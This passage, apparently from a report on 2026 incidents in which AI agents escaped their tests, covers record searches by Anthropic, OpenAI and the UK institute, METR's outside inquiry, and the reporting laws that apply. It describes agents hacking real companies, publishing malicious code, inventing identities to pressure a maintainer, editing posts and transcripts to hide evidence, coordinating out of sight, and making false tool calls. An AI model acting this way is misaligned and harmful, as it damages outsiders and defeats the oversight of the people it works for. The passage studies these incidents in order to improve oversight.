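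The second search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder cases. A separate check of recent internal evaluations had already found models exploiting faults in their sandboxes, though without compromising anything outside them.

### The four incidents

In each incident, Claude was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company, in a test that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

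| Model | What it did | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, taking credentials and user data | No run stopped on recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered one security company's database | The repository removed the package within about an hour; the session timed out while the model was preparing another |
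| An internal research model | Lost its target when the test machine shut down, then broke into an unrelated company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems in the Mythos 5 case belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The Opus 4.7 incident caused more direct damage. In September, Anthropic reported that the model had also deleted records, which it had not mentioned in its July account. It can therefore be worth rereading even the transcripts of known incidents.

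The earliest of the first three incidents dated to April, so at least one affected organisation had probably gone about three months without knowing. Anthropic took at least six months to find the January incident.

### Re-running the incidents

A transcript shows what a model did once. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident and two others to learn how typical the model's behavior was in each.

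In July, Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop as one reason for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It never did so when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always did when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. The model's original decision to stop may therefore have been luck. Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step could still be likely to stop eventually, but it does not know whether this one would have.

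Anthropic got much better results by adding an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every rerun, the model then ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Opus 4.7 also became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A company could easily make both changes to its own agents' instructions.

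Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 task from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, versus roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are useful for searching old records as well as comparing models. If a model behaves this badly when a certain fault is present, a company should look for every past run that had the fault, including runs where nothing obviously went wrong.

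### The UK institute's alert

The UK AI Security Institute found its own incident through general security monitoring. According to its *Incident Report*, an alert on the morning of 28 July showed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes. They discovered that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

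The behaviour had started on 25 July. The evaluation had no live monitoring, and the alert went off because one agent had sent its traffic by an unusual route. An agent that used only ordinary web traffic might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The evaluation had only 122 runs, so the institute could search all of them, using automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 by Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, is far higher than any rate in Anthropic's search, but the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and faulty prompts made some tasks look impossible.

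In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, so a later search of GitHub alone could have misled reviewers. The agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and some of those agents reused accounts it had set up. Reviewers can use links like these to search for every run that touched the same account.

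AISI has found no real-world harm from the behaviour, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. It is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### OpenAI's continuing review

OpenAI's search is larger and has lasted longer. At the end of July, CTech, an Israeli technology news site, relayed a Reuters report that the company had found more agents breaching their containment in internal tests. One source described those cases as limited and believed that none of those agents had left OpenAI's network, though it soon became clear that other agents had left it.

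Reuters reported on 25 September that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, according to a person briefed on the review. The number was still rising as staff went through the logs. The Jerusalem Post reprinted the story as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

OpenAI disclosed the same day that agents had sent 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the links were unlisted and that the images came from people who had not opted out of having their data used for training. The hosts had removed most of the images. OpenAI strips names and other identifying details from such data before using it, but a picture can identify someone without a name. The company declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real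 people or when its agents had posted them.

The review has continued to grow. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* describes an update of 30 September. By then, OpenAI was working back month by month through about 50 petabytes of records. After a broad search, AI models review the results three times, and human investigators examine what remains. The computing costs more than half a million dollars a day. One month into this work, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, but it expected to find more cases.

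By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. One incident can affect several organisations, so this figure does not mean that incidents had quadrupled since mid-September. OpenAI also sends a notice when it is unsure whether an agent reached anything private, and it counts cases where an agent only posted spam on a website.

In the best-documented of these cases, agents used the websites of four Australian government bodies in unauthorised ways in June. In one instance, the agents were researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions, an ordinary office task that is much closer to what customers ask of agents than a hacking exercise is. Zahn reports that OpenAI's review found the activity in mid-August and that the company notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. OpenAI says its agents accessed no individual patient, medical or crime records. Australia's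 prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the first notice had gone to a general government inbox. Anthropic sent notices three days after finding its first incidents, while OpenAI took about four weeks. OpenAI had far more cases to review, but the agencies could have been checking their systems during that time.

Outsiders have also found some of the agents' traces. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had connected OpenAI's agents with 12 more websites. On a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July, leaving links to help one another. The discovery shows that people without access to the transcripts can check part of the results of OpenAI's search. It does not prove that the search failed, because OpenAI may already have known about some of these sites without disclosing them.

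Meta has said its models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported in August. The Hugging Face incident prompted Google to search, and it found similar behaviour by its agents, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### What "we found no others" is worth

A search that finds nothing is strong evidence that no incident occurred only if it would probably have found one. In a hypothetical example, a company searches 80% of the relevant runs. Its filter keeps 90% of the incidents in those runs, its AI reviewer flags 80% of those, and its staff confirm 95% of the incidents flagged. The search would find about 55% of all incidents (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95).

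If one incident exists, this search has a 45% chance of missing it. If three exist, the chance of missing all of them is 0.45³, or about 9%.

| Share of incidents the search would find | Chance of finding none if 1 exists | If 3 exist | If 10 exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 55% | 45% | 9% | 0.03% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 6% |

So a fairly good search can rule out that it missed many incidents, but not that it missed one. The calculation also assumes that the search misses each incident independently, but incidents may share the feature that hides them. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts, and it would have missed every incident in that set, however many there were.

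Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the search works well. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), and if there were two more serious incidents, it would have a 28% chance of missing both. The staff also knew about the four incidents when they designed the search, and all four came from one kind of evaluation by one partner. The true detection rate may well be much higher than 47%, but these four cases are not enough to establish it.

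A better test would be useful because the second search relied on an AI model to read transcripts, as did the after-the-fact monitors that Mythos 5's reasoning misled. The search found the Mythos 5 case, but another agent's excuses might have misled it.

Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would give only limited reassurance. Anthropic's first pass discarded about 472 million. If staff read 100,000 of those and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or some 14,000 incidents among all the discarded transcripts. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 would contain no incidents about 5% of the time.

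Synthetic attacks, which OpenAI and Anthropic already use to test their monitors, would be more informative. A company could hide 100 of these attacks among the real transcripts, without telling the people running the search what the attacks look like, and count how many reach a human investigator. The attacks would have to include subtle misconduct, such as uploading a picture, as well as obvious hacking.

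The company can also use rerun rates to check its search. Suppose 50 past runs had the same fault, and reruns suggest that the model misbehaves in 30% of such runs. The company should then expect about 15 incidents. If its search found six, either the search missed more than half or the rerun rate is too high. With only 50 runs, people can read them all to find out which.

Two teams could also search the same records separately to estimate the total number of incidents. If each team finds four and two of those are the same, they have found six between them, but the total is probably closer to eight (4 × 4 ÷ 2) because each team appears to be finding about half. This method does not work for Anthropic's two searches because the second team already knew what the first had found.

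Even with these checks, a result applies only to the records searched. The kinds of transcript Anthropic lists come from its own testing and research, so finding no further serious incidents there is only weak evidence about agents working for customers. OpenAI had not yet searched the older months of its records when it reported finding nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. A business that wants to know whether its own agents have done something similar has to search its own logs, if it still has them.

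## Investigation by outsiders: access, method and limits

In the searches described so far, organisations examined their own records and decided what to disclose, so outsiders had little means of checking the results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers read its agents' transcripts, including the raw reasoning, and publish a report. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of AI usage credits from OpenAI for the analysis.

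The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to the misconduct. According to Cotra's personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the work started a week before OpenAI revealed more about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference.

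OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main message board, which had about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post. The investigators identified roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for whatever else they needed.

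### What the agents were trying to do

METR estimates that OpenAI's unreleased research model made up about 95% of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack. The other 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, though OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity filters for the test.

Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They could apparently have submitted it for full marks, because OpenAI had not included the transcript check described in the ExploitGym paper. The agents had read about that check and tried to hide the evidence of cheating in case OpenAI was using it. A deployer therefore cannot assume that telling agents about a check will deter them from cheating.

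More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined the attack. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents, and most had reasons for joining besides their interest in the scorer. The model labeled 89 as hoping for solutions or other agents' records, 66 as wanting credentials or shared infrastructure, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

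Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Recognising this rarely changed what they did. In one case where it did, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the email as social engineering. The second agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and a way into the company's servers.

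METR also searched for agents that thought of alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none tried. Some considered it outside their task, and others saw no way to do it. Deployers could remove the second obstacle by giving agents a simple way to report a problem, though nobody has shown that these agents would have used one.

The inquiry did not explain why many agents stopped at the same time, at around 01:30 on 12 July. By early that morning, all eleven of the attack's leading coordinators were no longer active. METR suspects that an outside process ended the runs but does not know which one. The attack may therefore have faded partly by accident.

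### Tracing messages back to runs

METR could not tell from the transcripts alone whether it had the right ones, so it checked them against the message board. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that posted each one. If the search failed, the message author's transcript might be missing or incomplete.

On the second visit, when METR had about 285 transcripts, 15 of the sampled messages were about the attack. METR's search traced only three to their authors. OpenAI traced six of the same 15, so METR's search had missed some. OpenAI then tried to trace about 300 messages clearly about the attack and succeeded with a quarter of them. METR had warned in its draft that it might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited it back to examine a larger collection.

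This time the search found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, so METR estimates its coverage of the board at a little over 90%. With 100 messages, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly below 90%. METR separately estimated that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity was lost when their workspaces reset, which is consistent with this result.

The estimate applies only to the board, so an agent that took part in the attack without using the board could be missing from both collections. OpenAI believes the board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully. OpenAI made its copy of the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they deleted enough to matter.

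A reviewer could use the same method when a customer's agent has damaged a supplier's records. The reviewer would pick 100 changes from the supplier's logs and try to match each to a run. If 40 had no match, either some transcripts were missing or somebody else had made those changes.

### More text than people can read

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and OpenAI withheld more exact figures. If each of the 1,300 transcripts contained 2 million tokens, an illustrative figure, they would total 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.95 billion words at three quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read them all, or 65 years of full-time work.

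On the same assumptions, three people reading for eight hours a day could finish about one and a half transcripts in six days. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting METR process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, AI models could read the whole collection once in under seven minutes.

Ordinary office agents will often leave much shorter records. If the record of one expense agent run is 20,000 tokens long, a person can read it in an hour, and 100 like it in two and a half working weeks. People could investigate many incidents of that size themselves, using AI models mainly to find the runs worth reading.

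### AI models as investigators

METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and these agents often directed others. The agents searched the full collection for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could but did not have time to read much of the output from three of the twelve searches.

The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the false tool calls, which METR discovered only through further analysis. Results also depended heavily on how METR defined the behaviour. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches found around 50%.

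METR was also concerned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and presented it as a routine check. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, because other agents had approved the submission. Neither analyst had said anything plainly false, but someone who read only their summaries would have underestimated how serious the agent's actions were.

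Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out, and worried that reading about agents working together might make Sol more inclined to side with them. Ordinary error seems more likely than deliberate deception, because METR saw many errors, but either could make the agents look better than they were.

The investigators' findings of misconduct are therefore more reliable than their findings that misconduct was rare. A person can check a reported case by reading the relevant passage, but the conclusion that agents seldom thought about evading human detection depends on the AI analysts not having missed or excused other cases. OpenAI's own researchers had the same impression, but they were not independent.

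Readers of METR's LessWrong post about the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked whether METR could have used Claude or an open-weight model instead. METR's report does not make this clear. Sending the transcripts to a competitor would have exposed information that OpenAI wanted to keep secret, but an open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own computers, as one had on Hugging Face's. It would have helped even to have two unrelated models read the same 50 transcripts, so that the investigators could examine the cases where the models disagreed.

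METR believes that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an inquiry of this size would have been impossible in the available time without AI.

### What the inquiry left out

METR published its own proposal for such inquiries on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to track serious misbehaviour by agents and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst cases. A full investigation might take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

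| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and how their reasoning developed | Included |
| Whether agents deceived people or worked together | Included |
| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Excluded |
| Whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Excluded |
| How training led to the behaviour, and whether planned fixes would address it | Excluded |
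| Investigators can run every model involved | They could not run the main model |
| Investigators can interview staff | They questioned nine researchers |
| Investigators can search training data for similar behaviour | Not part of the inquiry |

OpenAI asked METR to include the one about ExploitGym, a question METR had not proposed. It was worth asking because the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. But it draws attention to a test that others designed, while the excluded question about training concerns OpenAI's own decisions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. This might explain why the agents followed one another's instructions, but METR could not pursue it.

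The review period also left out important events. OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July, from the first time a model gained administrator access to Artifactory to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This excludes the first message boards in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, though the period is sensible for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face alone. METR read only one transcript from before 6 July. Besides OpenAI's safeguards, the agreement excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

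Lack of access to the main model may have been the most serious limit. Anthropic changed its mind about Mythos 5 largely because it could rerun the model with altered evidence. The investigators at OpenAI had only the agents' actions and written reasoning, so they could not test whether a stated reason had affected what an agent did. Their report is good evidence of how the attack unfolded but much weaker evidence of what a similar model would do next, which matters most in deciding on a restart.

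### Control over the published report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could always describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, and tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each redaction. OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and some figures on the size of the experiments. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

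OpenAI returned comments or redactions on four occasions in August. It also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR writes that it stands by its substantive conclusions, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes METR's inquiry as a "third-party assessment" that informed OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and both reports rely on data that OpenAI supplied, so agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between separate sources. Hugging Face's logs provide a more independent check, but only on what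 happened to its systems.

### Was it independent?

One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit the text and METR's access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill. In this reader's view, OpenAI gets the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. The reader praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another reader complained that the team was far too small and the questions far too narrow, and that using the same model to analyse the transcripts would "fail catastrophically" if models were conspiring.

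METR had the transcripts of the agents that created and organised the main July board, and it disclosed that earlier events were out of scope. A third commenter therefore goes too far in saying that METR should have withdrawn or protested publicly when it learned that the agents' collaboration had begun before the main period under investigation. But the commenter is right that the July transcripts may not show where the habit of collaborating came from, since the main model had gone through training while an earlier board was available.

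METR replies that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, even while the company is still investigating. OpenAI's staff answered questions openly during a busy period, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the investigators back. METR calls this an excellent precedent.

The return visits are the best evidence for METR's position. When the investigators wrote in a draft that their data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them more, although it could have stopped cooperating after the first visit if it had wanted only favourable publicity. The investigators also published findings that OpenAI had little reason to advertise, including the false tool calls.

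But the critics are right that OpenAI controlled the inquiry. It set the dates and the limits of the questions, selected the data and could edit the result, so calling the inquiry "independent" is generous. METR's conclusions deserve considerable trust on the questions it examined, but readers have no comparable assurance about the questions that were excluded.

### The comparison with air accidents

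The commenter who objected to OpenAI's editorial control wanted a neutral investigator with "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US government agency that investigates air accidents, can compel companies to provide evidence. The manufacturer and the airline usually help establish the facts, but the board determines the probable cause and publishes its own report.

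The comparison shows that an investigator can use a company's expertise without letting it edit the conclusions. METR had less time and material than air-accident investigators, who often take a year or more and can examine another aircraft of the same type. METR had six days on site and could not run another copy of the main model.

Companies also cannot refuse an NTSB investigation, so the board has less reason to worry, as METR did, that a harsh report will jeopardize its future access. The commenter wants the law to require AI companies to submit to investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity. That would remove much of METR's dilemma, although investigators would still need staff who understood the company's systems and were willing to explain them.

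Early voluntary investigations would still be useful even if investigations became compulsory. METR published its report 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, while other developers were still searching their records for similar cases. A quick, narrow inquiry is a reasonable first step, as METR's proposal allows, if someone with wider access later examines what it left out.

The comparison is harder to apply to a customer's agent because several companies may each hold part of its records. An investigator invited by only one of them would see only part of the incident. A business that expects to need an outside inquiry should agree in advance with its suppliers on what each will preserve and share.

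### METR's agreement with Anthropic

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate the four incidents in which Claude had entered outsiders' systems. The terms are more generous than OpenAI's were. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, but the two parties can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

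The extra access could let reviewers answer questions that METR had to leave aside at OpenAI, such as whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern. The work may also be easier in one respect because the incidents involved only seven runs and the agents did not work together. Three people could read much of this record themselves, but would still need AI models to search other transcripts for similar behaviour.

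METR does not appear to have published its report on these incidents by early December 2026. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in November, but an extension or a review of confidential material could easily explain the delay.

METR published two other assessments of Anthropic that autumn, on considerably different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, assessed that section using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers had accepted the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

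The investigators had much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, saying the material could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

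An investigator with wide access can reach better-informed conclusions, but readers may see less of the evidence behind them. METR's right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers know when they are relying on the investigator's judgement. Redactions could matter just as much in the report on the Claude incidents, since an explanation of how training produced the behaviour would probably draw on material that Anthropic keeps from its competitors.

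## Who is responsible for watching, reporting and intervening

Much of the oversight that followed the July break-in was voluntary. OpenAI invited METR in, and Anthropic decided for itself how many transcripts to search. Laws in Europe and the United States impose duties on developers and deployers, but lawmakers wrote most of these laws with other kinds of harm in mind, and several have not taken effect yet.

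### Four questions about one agent

Suppose a company builds an expense agent on a developer's model, and the agent emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger. Responsibility here could mean four things. Who can stop the agent depends on technical access. The company can end the run, and the developer can cut off the model. Law, contracts and company policy determine who must watch the agent. Any duty to report the leak depends on whether it is serious enough to meet a legal threshold. Courts and contracts determine who pays the supplier, usually much later.

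Different parties are often responsible for watching an agent, reporting problems and intervening. A developer may be able to stop an agent that it has no duty to watch, and a company may have to pay for a fault that only the developer could have found.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the agent | Who must watch it | Who must report | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's internal agents | The developer | The developer, mostly under its own safety framework | The developer, if the incident meets a legal threshold | The developer |
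| A product the developer hosts | The developer; the user, if there is a stop control | The developer; a business user too, if the use is high-risk under EU law | The developer; a business user must alert it | The developer, within the limits of its terms; the user, for careless use |
| A company's agent built on a developer's model | The company; the developer can cut off the model | The company for the agent, the developer for the model | The company for the agent, the developer for the model | The company first; it may recover some of the money from the developer |
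| An open-weight model someone runs alone | That person | That person, if the use is high-risk | That person; the original developer, in some cases, if it learns of the incident | That person, if the victim can find them and they have the money |

The third arrangement is the most complicated. Under EU law, a company that puts an AI system into service under its own name is a "provider", even if the model comes from someone else. The company with the expense agent could therefore be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties, although it cannot inspect the model.

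### European duties to watch and to keep logs

The strictest oversight duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems for certain sensitive uses, such as judging a person's creditworthiness or choosing among job applicants, and safety components of regulated products. An agent that assesses loan applications would normally be high-risk, but an expense agent probably would not be.

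The Act's rules on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require the provider to build a high-risk system that people can monitor, override and interrupt. The stop button, or its equivalent, must halt the system "in a safe state". This is hard to achieve with an agent that pays claims before it records them, because stopping it between the two steps could leave a payment unrecorded.

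The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. Such a duty to intervene is rare in AI law.

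The condition that overseers have "support" could turn out to be important. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a finding that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout, partly because they face thousands of alerts a day. A deployer that appointed one trained employee to review everything its agents did might meet the other conditions without giving that employee enough support.

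High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and deployers must keep those logs for at least six months. Some developers have kept customers' data for only 30 days by default, but even six months would not always be enough. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January, so some of the relevant logs could already have been more than six months old. The duty covers only logs the deployer controls. A company that receives a summary of its agent's reasoning must keep the summary, but the rule does not entitle it to the full reasoning.

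None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The timing was a coincidence, since Parliament had adopted its position in June.

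Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Few agents may stay exempt for long, because companies often replace the underlying models. However, regulators will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change.

### Serious incidents and whom to tell

The AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems and requires a provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities.

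The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which is sensible because early diagnoses are often wrong. It must also investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. For example, a company that hurriedly retrained its model might lose the version that investigators needed to rerun.

The Commission had expected this reporting rule to apply from August 2026, and the postponement did not explicitly include it. But the postponement did cover the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those apply, it is unclear which systems a provider would have to report on.

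Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (text of the Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). The AI Office could enforce this duty only from 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face.

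The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists them as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

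A report under the code must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also watch media reports and incident databases for cases they have missed, and give outsiders a way to report. Outside reporting would suit incidents like the edits to the chemistry wiki, which outside researchers linked to OpenAI's agents.

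California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. These incidents include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Members of the public can also report incidents.

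| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Do incidents in internal testing count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National regulator, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Generally not before the system is on the market |
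| EU code, most capable models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Unclear for unreleased models |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if the threat is imminent | Yes, if severe enough, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it |

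Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

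### Would the incidents of 2026 have counted?

The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype, and the AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. However, the European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system. The Act exempts purely internal uses, unless the model has systemic risk. A developer whose staff in Europe rely on an unreleased model for their daily work may therefore have a duty to report. The argument for that duty is much weaker if the model is a prototype being run on a benchmark.

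GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, made up only a small share of the attacking agents, but the code sets no minimum share. OpenAI could reply that no customer had the version with its cybersecurity filters turned off, but that seems a weak reason not to report a breach of another company's production servers.

California's SB 53 applies whether or not a model is public. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. But the break-in was far less severe than a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

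The remaining possibility is that the incident was reportable under SB 53's rule on deception, because the agents produced false tool calls in a test designed to measure hacking, not lying. But METR found only obvious attempts, which would hardly have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The year's most closely studied agent incident may therefore not have been reportable in California, where OpenAI is based.

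Even where a reporting duty applied, it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July and a 15-day limit on 4 August. OpenAI had informed Hugging Face on the first day and the public on the second. The signals that mattered had appeared in May and June, before anyone outside was seriously harmed, and probably none of these laws would have required a report on them. The EU code comes closest, because its signatories have to re-examine their safety frameworks after certain near misses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

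These reports also go to governments, not to the organisations whose systems an agent has entered. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with other parts of government. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the Legislature each year from 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed.

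Confidentiality probably makes developers more open. But the Australian agencies that waited about four weeks to hear from OpenAI would have gained little from a prompt report to a regulator in another country. A duty to notify affected organisations within days would help them more. Data protection law already imposes a similar duty for leaks of personal data, but an agent can do a lot of damage without touching personal data.

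### Who pays for the harm

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the blame with somebody else. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

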